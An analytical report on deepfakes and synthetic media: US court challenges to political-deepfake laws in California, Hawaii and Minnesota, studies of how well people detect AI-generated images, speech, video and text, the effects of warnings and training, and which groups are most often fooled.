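Parody is difficult for any of these tests because it has to resemble the real thing, and some people will miss the joke. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI-generated imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire", according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk then shared it without saying that it was a parody or that the voice was AI-generated. It received over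 100 million views, according to Kohls's complaint.

California's lawyers, Bonta, Binsacca and Liska (2025), argued in *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* that AB 2839 would not cover a parody just because a few viewers mistook it for fact. They borrowed a test from defamation law, which depends on whether a hypothetical reasonable reader could be misled, not on whether some actual readers were. They wrote that a reasonable person knows that a *Saturday Night Live* sketch about the president is not a recording of the president, and would not believe an edited video in which California's governor takes the first step on the moon.

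Judge John Mendez disagreed that this protected Kohls. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) notes that "ordinary people" had mistaken the challengers' satirical videos for authentic ones, and concludes that the law would therefore cover the videos. It adds that a parody could violate the law without fooling anyone, because it only had to appear authentic.

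The judge's inference is questionable, because a reasonable person might not believe a parody even if five viewers in a hundred do. Similarly, under American consumer law, an advertisement isn't deceptive just because a few buyers misread it. But the state had weakened its own position. It had told the court that a voter who came across the Harris video could have concluded it was real. At a later hearing, its lawyer took no position on whether the law covered that video, the best-known example, so a comedian could hardly be expected to know whether it covered a new one.

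### The speech argument and California's reply

Mendez struck down AB 2839 mainly because it restricted political speech too broadly. Under the First Amendment, a state that regulates such speech by its content must normally show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The court accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. It cited, as an example of the danger, robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's urged people not to vote.

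The judge thought, however, that California could have passed a narrower law, such as one that prohibited only false statements about when, where or how to vote, or one that allowed only candidates who had been harmed to sue. Under AB 2839, almost anyone who saw a prohibited video could sue, including over a repost. The law also applied to fakes likely to harm a candidate but not to flattering ones, which the judge considered viewpoint discrimination.

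Bonta and colleagues replied that the law was already narrow. It covered only people who knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and for most content it applied only in the 120 days before an election. They argued that corrections could not replace the law, because deepfakes spread quickly, often through private groups that officials cannot see, and keep influencing viewers even after they learn the content is fake. The challengers' expert countered that crowdsourced corrections such as Community Notes on X already worked at scale. The judge found that the state had not shown such alternatives would fail.

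The state's claim about lasting influence also fits poorly with its own law. If a deepfake affects people who know it is fake, a test based on what a reasonable person believes will miss some of the harm, and a disclaimer won't prevent that harm. Yet AB 2839 allowed satirical deepfakes if they carried a disclaimer.

The state had a better argument for putting that disclaimer inside the video. Kohls's own label disappeared when Musk shared the clip, but text in the footage would have reached Musk's followers too. The state's lawyers added that a label would not spoil a parody, because a parody usually works only if viewers recognise it as one. Mendez replied that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and that the required lettering would often fill the whole screen. The EU's AI Act allows a less intrusive disclosure for evidently satirical work. But Mendez would not have upheld the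 rule even with smaller lettering, because it would then have required labels on satire but not on more harmful, humourless fakes.

The judge also found the law too vague, partly because a video's effect on a candidate's prospects depends on who sees it. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and alienate other voters. California would therefore have needed to specify a reference audience both for judging whether the clip looked authentic and for judging whether it was likely to do harm. The statute specified one, a reasonable person, only for authenticity.

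The order stops California from enforcing the law, but only against the named challengers. California appealed in September 2025, and Kohls's lawyers still list the case as open.

### Hawaii and Minnesota

A federal judge in Hawaii reached a similar result in January 2026, in a case brought by O'Brien and the satirical website The Babylon Bee. The judge held that Hawaii's Act 191 discriminated by content and speaker and restricted protected political speech, according to The Washington Times (2026). The law exempted media with a disclaimer, but in a video the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout and be at least as large as any other text. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, people had mistaken some of The Babylon Bee's satire for real news, and fact-checkers had examined it. Hawaii agreed to settle in May, according to the challengers' lawyers at Alliance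 Defending Freedom (*The Babylon Bee victorious in lawsuit challenging anti-free-speech law in Hawaii*).

Choosing a different viewer would probably not have saved either law. A stricter test, such as whether a video would fool nearly everyone, would have covered less satire, but California would still have punished unflattering fakes and permitted flattering ones. A test that protected the most easily fooled voters would have covered more satire and made the free speech problem worse.

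The reasonable person mattered more in Minnesota. Kohls challenged that state's law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. The trial judge ruled that Kohls had no standing to sue because his video was labelled as parody, so it wouldn't deceive anyone and the law did not threaten him, according to MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*. A federal appeals court agreed in February 2026, the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports.

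The appeals court did find that Franson had standing, according to Mealey's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026), but it refused to block the law for her because she had waited 16 months before asking. The different rulings on standing suggest that the law may not cover footage its maker posts with a label, but may cover the same footage when someone else shares it without one.

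This approach gives satirists a fairly simple way to protect themselves, by adding a label, though they may not want one. It also explains how a reasonable person could miss the joke, since someone who sees only an unlabelled repost has less information than someone who sees the original. But an unlabelled parody is not always deceptive, and the Minnesota rulings do not establish how obvious a joke must be to need no label. The challengers argued that whether a video is "realistic" to a "reasonable person" is too subjective a test for a criminal law, and in March 2026 they petitioned the appeals court to rehear the case.

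## How well do people recognise synthetic media, and what do their scores show?

People looking for AI-generated content usually do better than chance, but often not by much. In several studies from 2026, they got about a third of their answers wrong, and they rejected real items about as often as they accepted fake ones. These scores don't directly measure how many people the toy shop's robot-dog video would fool, because few of its viewers would be looking for AI.

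### How a detection study works

Many detection studies use forced choice, in which participants see or hear one item at a time and have to call it real or fake. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent videos of everyday scenes. Nine were real, and the researchers made the other nine with the video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. After each video, participants said whether it was real or generated, how certain they were and how likely they would be to share it.

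Other designs make the task easier or allow for doubt. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 people some faces singly and others in pairs, one real and one fake. Participants did better overall with pairs, but people who come across a fake profile picture seldom have a real one to compare it with. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, let people answer "unsure". Participants did so 5.4% of the time, and the accuracy figures exclude those answers, which would have been guesses in a forced choice.

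In any study, overall accuracy depends on the mix of real and fake items. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, paid crowd workers, who do small tasks online, to judge two sets of 48 videos. In each set, 36 videos had altered sound, pictures or both. Ten workers judged each video, and the researchers took the majority's answer. In one set, the majority recognised 92% of the authentic videos but only 28% of the altered ones, for an overall accuracy of 44%. Calling every video fake would have scored 75%. The workers' same recognition rates would give an overall accuracy of 60% if half the videos were authentic, and 89% in a feed where 95% were, although the workers would be no better at spotting a fake.

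### Separating skill from suspicion

Researchers can avoid this problem by counting hits and false alarms separately. A hit is a fake that the participant calls fake, and a false alarm is a real item that the participant calls fake. They can then use signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, to calculate separate measures of skill and suspicion from the two rates.

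The theory assumes that every item gives a viewer some impression of artificiality. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, so a real video with odd lighting can look more artificial than a good fake. The viewer answers "fake" whenever the impression passes a certain cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average fake and the average real item, measured in standard deviations:

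d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Response bias, written c, describes where the viewer puts the cutoff:

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(90%) is 1.28. A d′ of zero means the viewer can't tell real media from fake. The viewer leans towards answering "fake" if c is negative and "real" if it is positive.

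Suppose one group of viewers labels 70% of fake videos and 30% of real ones as fake. Its d′ is 0.524 − (−0.524), or about 1.05, and its c is 0. A second group labels 90% of fake videos and 60% of real ones as fake. Its d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03, and its c is −½(1.28 + 0.25) = −0.77. The two groups are about equally able to tell real from fake, but the second is more suspicious. A newspaper that reported only the share of fakes caught would probably describe the second group as much better at spotting AI.

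These measures are particularly useful for judging whether training works. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts trained on 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which could have taught them simply to answer "AI" more often. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while the 0.12 shift in c towards "AI" was not statistically significant, so the training seems to have improved their skill.

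A high d′ can mislead if researchers pool many viewers' ratings. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, had 271 people rate silent five-second clips on a five-point scale and report a d′ of 7.01. A neutral viewer with that score would make about one mistake in 4,000 judgements. But the researchers averaged everybody's ratings for each clip before they calculated d′, so individual mistakes largely cancelled out. For most kinds of fake, this left no false alarms. Since z(0) is minus infinity, calculating d′ from such data means replacing the zero with a small number, and the result depends heavily on the number chosen. Because the figure describes pooled opinions, it doesn't show how well one person watching an advertisement at home would recognise a fake.

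### Are listeners becoming more suspicious of real speech?

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about audio clips. Each clip had a 50% chance of being real. The fakes came from 138 systems that turn text into speech or convert one voice into another. A 2021 study had used the same game with 472 people and 13 systems, so the researchers could compare the two studies.

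Listeners recognised 71.2% of the fakes in 2026, slightly fewer than the 72.9% in 2021. The share of real recordings they accepted as real fell much further, from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust authentic speech but have not become worse at hearing the traces of synthesis.

The figures support the second part of this conclusion better than the first. The pooled percentages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in 2026, while response bias (c) moved from 0 to −0.10. If listeners had become more suspicious but no less sensitive, they would have rejected more real and fake clips and caught about 80% of the fakes. They caught 71%, so they had also become less able to tell real clips from fake ones.

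The fakes are part of the explanation. Listeners recognised 75.4% of the clips from an older family of speech systems, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. The real recordings had also changed. They came from three collections, one of which dates from 2022, so the 2021 players could not have heard the same set of clips. Some of the new recordings may sound more artificial. The players had also chosen to take part, and those in 2026 may have been warier to begin with. Playing the old recordings to new listeners would show more clearly how much of the distrust is new.

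### Photographs and faces

Newer image generators do not always make more convincing faces. Guo and colleagues tested how well people who had not yet been trained could spot fake faces from five generators released between 2020 and 2025. When participants saw one face at a time, they were right about 57% of the time with fakes from StyleGAN2, the oldest system, 78% with GPT-5's image generator and 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers think the newer systems' faces often look too polished, which people notice at a glance, whereas StyleGAN2 leaves small flaws in hair or earrings that people have to look for. A user who asked a new system for a plain, badly lit snapshot might get a more convincing result.

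The highest scores for single images come from a fairly easy task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, reanalysed the answers of 1,667 adults who had judged portraits one at a time. The fakes were AI recreations of real portraits, made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in July 2025. Participants were right 85% of the time and mistook real portraits for fakes about as often as fakes for real ones. They had first practised on four portraits with feedback, and every item was a single face from a curated set. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may be learning what AI images look like, but they can't test this with their data.

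People did worse with the kinds of photographs that customers send to insurers and online shops. Tan and colleagues collected 200 real pictures of subjects such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and used six image generators to imitate each one. The 136 participants, who had no specialised forensic training, were right 64.8% of the time. They missed 34.6% of the fakes and judged 35.8% of the real photographs to be fake.

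Recognition depended heavily on the generator. Participants recognised 93% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They distinguished Gemini images from real photographs very poorly, with a d′ of about 0.33, but were still somewhat more likely to call a Gemini image fake than a real one, which they called fake 35.8% of the time. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% as indistinguishable from chance because it is close to 50%, but guessing produces 50% only if people also call half of the real photographs fake.

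The same participants were more suspicious of receipts than of pictures of damaged electronics. They called 51.3% of the real receipts fake, compared with 31.2% of the real electronics photographs. They also caught more of the fake receipts (70.9%) than of the fake electronics photographs (56.9%). A court that relied on such viewers would risk rejecting genuine receipts and accepting fake photographs of a cracked phone screen.

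### Video and text

For the everyday videos in *Sure Enough to Share?*, average accuracy was 62.5%, with a d′ of 0.66 and a c of 0.02. Accuracy was higher in Chen and Goh's (2026) *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, where 195 adults aged 21 to 40 recognised 72% of deepfakes and 79% of real videos. These clips had sound and showed public figures, so participants could also consider whether the person was likely to say such a thing. Each participant judged only four videos from a set of 20, and other clips could have given quite different percentages.

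The crowd workers studied by Soprano and colleagues were more likely to accept an altered video than to reject an authentic one, even though three-quarters of the videos were altered. Individual workers rejected 22.5% of the authentic videos in each of two sets. They accepted 54.7% of the altered videos in the first set, which consisted mostly of clips of six to nine seconds, and 36.7% in the second, where videos typically lasted nearly a minute. In both sets, workers missed about 60% of the videos in which both sound and pictures were altered, possibly because a new voice and new lip movements can match each other.

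The table compares these results. For the everyday videos, d′ and c are averages over participants, and elsewhere they follow from the pooled percentages.

| Material | Study | Fakes recognised | Real items accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Speech | Müller and Choong | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Portraits | Kim and colleagues | 84.7% | 85.7% | 2.09 | 0.02 |
| Evidence photographs | Tan and colleagues | 65.4% | 64.2% | 0.76 | −0.02 |
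| Everyday videos | Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 63.5% | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Videos of public figures | Chen and Goh | 72.3% | 79.0% | 1.40 | 0.11 |
| Altered videos, shorter clips | Soprano and colleagues | 45.3% | 77.5% | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Altered videos, longer clips | Soprano and colleagues | 63.3% | 77.5% | 1.10 | 0.21 |

The two photographic studies differ from each other more than either differs from the speech study, and the choice of generator alone can change accuracy by 30 or 40 percentage points. These results therefore don't show that photographs are easier to judge than speech.

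Short texts can be harder still. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) found that people correctly told real product reviews from AI-written ones only 50.8% of the time. Participants were too sceptical of positive reviews and too ready to believe fake negative ones. But in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, human questioners did better than chance at telling the answers of GPT-4 and GPT-5 from those of people.

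Earlier research was less encouraging. Müller and Choong report that a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, covering 56 studies and 86,155 participants, found an accuracy of 55.5% overall and 62% for audio. Frank and colleagues published a large cross-country study of images, audio and text the same year. Tan and colleagues report that its participants often did no better than chance and tended to mistake AI-generated items for human work. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Köbis and colleagues in which neither raising awareness nor offering money helped people detect deepfakes.

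The older studies often found a bias towards accepting items as real. In most of the 2026 studies in the table, that bias is small or absent. People may have become less trusting as AI content spread, but the difference may also come from changes in the items and instructions used. Only the speech game repeated the same procedure several years apart.

### Do people know how good they are?

Before seeing any videos, participants in *Sure Enough to Share?* expected to get 61.9% right on average, close to their actual average of 62.5%. Quotas made the sample resemble the US population in age, gender and race, but participants came from an online recruitment service, so they were not a random sample of the country.

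People predicted their scores accurately on average, but individual errors were large. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%. The two groups made similar predictions despite their very different scores. Xue and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most.

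Luck probably explains much of the pattern. If everyone had been equally skilled, with a 62.5% chance of judging each video correctly, scores on 18 videos would still have had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with the actual 14. Many people in the bottom quarter must therefore have been unlucky, and would look less overconfident if they took the test again. Even so, participants' predictions are a poor guide to their individual scores.

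When asked to place themselves among 100 American adults, people also chose a position that was, on average, 12.8 points above their actual rank among the participants. Some may still have judged their national position correctly, because people who do online studies could be better than average at spotting AI.

Confidence in a particular answer is more informative. In the study of evidence photographs, accuracy rose from about 30% when participants chose 2 on a seven-point confidence scale to 82% when they chose 7. But Chen and Goh found that participants were as confident about deepfakes as about real videos, even though they were less accurate about the deepfakes.

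Misplaced certainty may also affect what people share. Xue and colleagues found that people who were more certain than their accuracy justified were more willing to share videos they believed to be human-made, and less willing to share ones they believed to be AI-generated. The researchers asked about certainty and sharing one after the other, so the answers may have influenced each other. But if the link is real, then among viewers who mistake a fake for a human-made video, the most confident would spread it the most.

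### Would people notice without being asked?

Almost all of these scores come from studies in which researchers told participants to look for AI-generated items, and at least half the items were fake. Ordinary viewers aren't told to look for them and don't have the same reason to be suspicious.

Suppose that 20 of the next 1,000 videos in somebody's feed are AI-generated, and that the person judges them as the participants in *Sure Enough to Share?* did. The person would correctly flag 12 of the 20 but would also flag 358 of the 980 real videos, so only about 3% of the flagged videos would be AI-generated. In practice, people probably doubt a video only when something looks very wrong, since it is hard to believe that they reject a third of the real videos in their feeds.

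A higher cutoff means missing more fakes. If the same person rejected only 5% of real videos and their d′ stayed at 0.66, they would catch about 16% of the AI-generated ones. This calculated figure assumes that people look just as carefully when nobody has asked them to. If they look less carefully, they will miss more.

In other ways, fakes could be easier to spot in ordinary life than in the laboratory. Participants usually see an item without its caption, comments or the poster's name. Those details can expose a fake, as can local knowledge like that of the hotel worker in Perak. Researchers also select the items they test, and much of the synthetic media that people come across elsewhere may be cruder. Xue and colleagues screened their AI videos for realism and tried them out on 100 people before choosing the final set. The speech game showed fakes more often if earlier players had found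 them difficult.

Few experiments measure what viewers conclude when nobody has mentioned AI. The closest evidence comes from the groups that received no warning in three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026). In one experiment, people watched a minute of what appeared to be secretly filmed footage in which John Carter, a fictional local official, admitted taking a bribe. Some saw the original video of an actor, and others saw a deepfake in which software had replaced the actor's face.

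The researchers first asked whether Carter was guilty. Without any warning, 32 of the 37 people who saw the deepfake thought he was and cited the video as a reason, as did 35 of the 39 who saw the original. The researchers then asked whether the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The average was 0.27 for the deepfake and 0.33 for the original, so people were unsure about both and could not tell them apart.

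These groups are small, and a person may suspect a video and still believe what it shows. But most viewers relied on the footage when asked about Carter, then expressed doubt when asked about the footage itself. A study that asked only about the footage could make viewers look much more cautious than they are.

### Does a warning undo the effect?

People who can't recognise a deepfake can be told that it is one. The EU's AI Act relies on this idea when it requires labels. Clark and Lewandowsky tested the idea by telling some participants, before a video began, that it had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

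The warning only partly reduced the deepfake's influence. In the bribery experiment that included unwarned groups, it lowered the share of participants who judged Carter guilty because of the deepfake from 86.5% to 47.1%. The share was 10.4% in a control group for whom the noise of a slot machine covered the incriminating words. In another experiment, where a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat, a warning lowered the corresponding share from 87.5% to 56%.

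Some viewers did not believe the warning, but that does not explain the whole effect. In the first of the three experiments, 52 of the 75 people who received a warning agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

A fake confession is no evidence of guilt, so participants who knew it was fake should have answered much like the control group, even though the warning did not say that Carter was innocent. They did not. Their answers may still be less irrational than they sound, because Carter never existed and participants may have treated the video as part of a story, much as a cinema audience thinks a character is guilty although it knows that the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out.

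Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) later tested a stronger warning in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. They gave 1,250 people in Britain a written account of a fictional hit-and-run, then showed most of them a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. The warning stated that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that "the content is likely to be false". Viewers who read it thought the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than people who had seen no video did.

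The warning also changed people's opinion of the video more than their opinion of the politician. It accounted for about 27% of the variation in whether participants thought the video was fake, but only 13% of the variation in how guilty they thought the politician was. The word "likely" left some room for the accusation to be true, so a little extra suspicion of the politician might have been reasonable. The case was fictional, as in the earlier experiments.

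Evaluators can't measure all of a deepfake's effects by asking viewers "Is this video real?" In a study of the robot-dog video, they should also ask viewers, including those who noticed the label, whether they think the toy can climb stairs.

### What warnings do to trust in real content

General warnings can make people doubt real footage without helping them identify fakes. In the bribery experiment, some participants read only a reminder to be "aware of the existence of deepfake videos". The reminder made no significant difference to whether they thought the video was fake, but it reduced their belief in Carter's guilt even when they watched the original recording, from an average of 2.18 to 1.49 on the scale from −3 to +3. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings altogether.

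Training can have a similar side effect. Guo and colleagues gave some participants a general lesson on the flaws in AI-generated faces. Among those tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5, overall accuracy on single images then fell from 88% to 81% because they rejected more real faces. Participants who instead learned about that system's specific flaws improved from 89% to 97%. The specific lesson seems to have taught people what to look for, while the general one seems to have made them more suspicious. But people who see an unfamiliar face online rarely know which system might have made it.

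A false label can also discredit a real recording. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the original bribery video was a deepfake, 65.8% judged Carter guilty because of it, compared with 89.7% without a warning. The same false label made little difference to the influencer's confession, where the shares were 78.9% with the label and 83.3% without a warning. The effect may depend on what is at stake or on who is speaking. A politician caught on camera could still try to benefit by calling the footage a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

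It is less clear how a label on one video affects trust in an unlabelled video that follows. Viewers might become more suspicious because the label reminds them that AI videos exist, or more trusting because they assume somebody would have labelled the second video if AI had made it. Spearing and colleagues cite several studies in which general warnings reduced trust in all content. This supports the first possibility, but those warnings were not attached to single items, as labels are. To test the second possibility, researchers would have to show people a feed in which only some of the AI videos carry labels, and compare trust in the unlabelled videos with trust in the same videos in a feed without labels.

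The EU's AI Act does not require people to label deepfakes they make in a personal capacity. Viewers who trust a video more because it has no label would therefore often be mistaken, even if every company obeyed the law.

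## Which people are fooled more often?

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists age, infirmity and credulity as traits that can make a group especially easy to mislead. In some experiments, adults in their sixties did much worse than adults in their twenties at telling AI-generated portraits from photographs, and children aged six to ten did no better than guessing. But other studies find no effect of age, or the opposite effect. Deaf people recognise most kinds of deepfake about as well as hearing people do.

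### Older adults

The largest age difference comes from the online portrait test that Kim and colleagues reanalysed. Participants in their twenties judged 88.5% of the portraits correctly, compared with 87.7% for those in their thirties, 80.5% in their forties, 71.8% in their fifties and 65.9% in their sixties. Sensitivity (d′) also fell with age, but response bias (c) stayed close to zero in every age group. Older participants accepted more fakes but also rejected more real photographs, so they were not more trusting.

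The decline with age depended on the device, according to *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, an earlier report on the same test. Accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age among the 1,330 people who used a phone, but by 0.23 among the 334 who used a computer. Over forty years, that is a loss of 24 points on a phone and 9 on a computer. A small screen may hide flaws, but people chose their own devices, so the older computer users may have been more comfortable with technology. Among phone users in their sixties, women scored 16 points lower than men. The sample came from online communities and social media and included nobody over 69.

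In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 61 younger adults (aged 18 to 37) and 86 older adults (60 to 89) each rate 80 faces in a brain scanner, on a scale equivalent to −5 for certainly fake and +5 for certainly real. Both groups gave real faces an average of about 0.2, but the younger adults gave the fakes 0.43 and the older adults gave them 1.28. Both groups thus found the fakes more convincing than real photographs, and the older group much more so. If the older adults had merely been more trusting, they would also have rated the real faces higher than the younger adults did.

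Other studies found different results for age. Müller and Choong found no meaningful age trend in their game with recorded speech, but they compared only people aged 18 to 49. Most of the decline in the portrait test came after people's thirties, so a study with that age range could easily miss it. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, the share of people who identified the deepfake rose by 3.3 percentage points with each additional ten years of age. But that study used only one deepfake, so the result may not hold for others. Washburn and colleagues note that earlier research on deepfake videos found no consistent relationship with age, though some of those studies included few older people.

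Older adults can also be more trusting without being less skilled at detecting lies. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* reports on 119 younger and older adults who judged whether other people were lying, with no AI involved. The two groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity (d′ was 0.60 for older adults and 0.40 for younger ones), but the older adults leaned further towards believing people (c was 0.44, compared with 0.12). The directive's word "credulity" fits this pattern but not the portrait results.

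### Children

In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), 37 children aged six to ten played a game over a video call. They watched a "SmartBot" write a story and make a picture of a dog, then judged whether each of 128 short texts and images came from the SmartBot or from a teacher called Ms. Shelby.

The children were right 49% of the time, compared with 59% for 49 adults aged 18 to 34 who judged the same items. The children did best with pictures of objects (54%) and worst with faces (43%). Older children did no better than younger ones, and neither vocabulary nor abstract reasoning predicted a child's score. The adults also scored poorly, so many of these items would have fooled the average consumer as well as a vulnerable one.

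Langer and colleagues conclude that children are biased towards seeing content as human-made. Their main evidence is a slightly negative d′ (−0.077), but d′ does not measure bias. A child who credited every item to the teacher, Ms. Shelby, would have a d′ of zero. The negative d′ means that the children credited AI-made items to her slightly more often than human-made ones, perhaps because the AI faces looked more typical.

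Children whose parents reported more device use at home did worse (correlation −0.52). Heavy users may have grown used to the look of AI content. They may also have expected it to be more polished than the test items, which came from older systems. The sample was small and affluent, with nearly three-quarters of the families earning at least $100,000 a year.

### Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers

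Disability has received much less attention than age. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested 80 people in person: 31 hearing people, 15 who were hard of hearing, 17 who were deaf and 17 who used cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve electrically. Each person judged 30 clips of American politicians and newscasters talking. Fifteen clips were authentic, two had altered sound, four had altered pictures and nine had both. None had captions.

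Hearing participants were right 88.0% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the other three groups together. Most of this gap came from authentic clips, which the three groups wrongly judged fake 29.7% of the time, compared with 11.2% for hearing participants. The three groups were worse at telling authentic clips from fake ones (a d′ of 1.47, compared with 2.35) and more inclined to call a clip fake (a c of −0.20, compared with 0.04).

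| Group | Authentic clips accepted | Fakes recognised: sound only | Fakes recognised: picture only | Fakes recognised: both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hearing | 88.8% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Hard of hearing | 71.1% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 85.9% |
| Deaf | 66.7% | 41.2% | 86.8% | 85.0% |
| Cochlear implant | 73.3% | 79.4% | 85.3% | 84.3% |

The groups recognised fakes about equally well when both sound and picture were altered, and they did not differ significantly when only the picture was altered. But when only the sound was altered, deaf participants could not hear the change. They called 41.2% of those clips fake, not significantly more than the 33.3% of authentic clips they called fake. Many were still confident, and 68% of their confident judgements about these clips were wrong, compared with 4% for hearing participants.

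Pasternak and colleagues argue that earlier research assumed a "default viewer" who can both see and hear the evidence. Such research could easily miss how often sound-only fakes fool deaf people. If one participant in a hundred were deaf, the sample's recognition of these fakes would fall only from 90.3% to 89.8%. Even a separate score for deaf people can mislead if it combines every kind of fake. Deaf participants recognised 79.6% of all the fakes, 7.5 points less than hearing participants, but the gap was 49 points for clips with only the sound altered and 2 points for clips with both sound and video altered.

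A cloned voice can mislead a deaf person who can't hear it only if captions or an interpreter convey its words. Suppose the toy shop takes real footage of a famous vet and adds a cloned voice praising its robot dog. A deaf customer who reads the captions gets the whole false endorsement without the audible clues that it is fake. The study did not test this, but the researchers suggest captions could also help, for instance by noting that a voice does not match the speaker.

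The numbers for each group are small. The 41.2% is based on 34 judgements, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 58%. The researchers used only one generator for each type of manipulation, chosen from those available in early 2025. Still, the gap for altered sound is too large to be due to chance, and it shows why a court should not treat deaf people as equally vulnerable to every deepfake.

### Education, language and experience with AI

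More education does not seem to offer much protection. The older adults in the brain-scanner study had about two more years of education than the younger ones, yet they found the fake faces more convincing. But the researchers did not set out to test education, and the effect of age may have hidden that of education.

General familiarity with technology is a weak predictor of who is fooled. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people who had heard of deepfakes, used the internet heavily or were proficient with social media did no better than others. In the speech game, people rated their computing skill from 1 to 5. Median accuracy was about 67% at each rating from 1 to 4, and 72% at 5. Langer and colleagues cite a study of adults by Chein and colleagues in which people with stronger abstract reasoning were better at recognising AI-generated text, while those who spent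 more time online were worse at recognising AI content.

Experience with AI may help somewhat more. Phone users in the portrait test who reported more exposure to AI tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.25), but exposure accounted for only about 5% of the decline in scores with age. Confidence accounted for about 17%, but people rated their confidence after the test, so those who found the portraits difficult may have reported less confidence for that reason.

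There is little evidence on how language affects who is fooled. Müller and Choong cite research by Mai and colleagues in which people detected fake speech with similar accuracy, about 73%, in English and Mandarin. This suggests that fakes are not much easier to detect in one language than in the other, but it doesn't show whether people are worse at judging speech in a language they learned later. Someone with limited English might miss an unnatural phrase, or might pay more attention to the speaker's face.

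### People who do unusually well

Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, are somewhat better than others at spotting AI-generated ones. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed faces one at a time to 63 super-recognisers and two control groups of about the same size. The super-recognisers caught 41% of the fakes, compared with 31% and 30% for the control groups. In a separate experiment, they were also better at picking the fake from a pair, where habitually answering "fake" gives no advantage.

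Even so, the super-recognisers mistook most of the fakes for real people. Scores also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of about 20 percentage points. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen super-recogniser would have only about a 63% chance of catching more fakes than a randomly chosen member of the first control group.

Skill at detecting AI-generated content in one medium may not carry over to another. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people did better than chance with both faces and voices, but that the two skills did not reflect a single general ability. A police officer who is good at spotting fake profile pictures could therefore be only average at recognising a cloned voice on the phone.

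### Does training last, and does it transfer?

Brief training can help people spot fake faces. Gray and colleagues spent about five minutes showing new participants flaws in such faces, such as badly drawn hair or a missing tooth, and then gave feedback on ten practice faces. Trained participants did better than chance, and the training helped super-recognisers and ordinary participants about equally. This suggests that super-recognisers' advantage does not come from noticing these flaws, because they would then have gained less from the training.

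Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, describe training people to find specific flaws as largely ineffective, and instead direct attention to the overall impression a face makes. According to the University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, they taught people to consider six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. AI faces often tend towards a statistical average, as Scientific American explains, so they can look a little too balanced and bland. The weakness of this approach is that a fraudster can generate many faces and pick a lopsided, memorable one.

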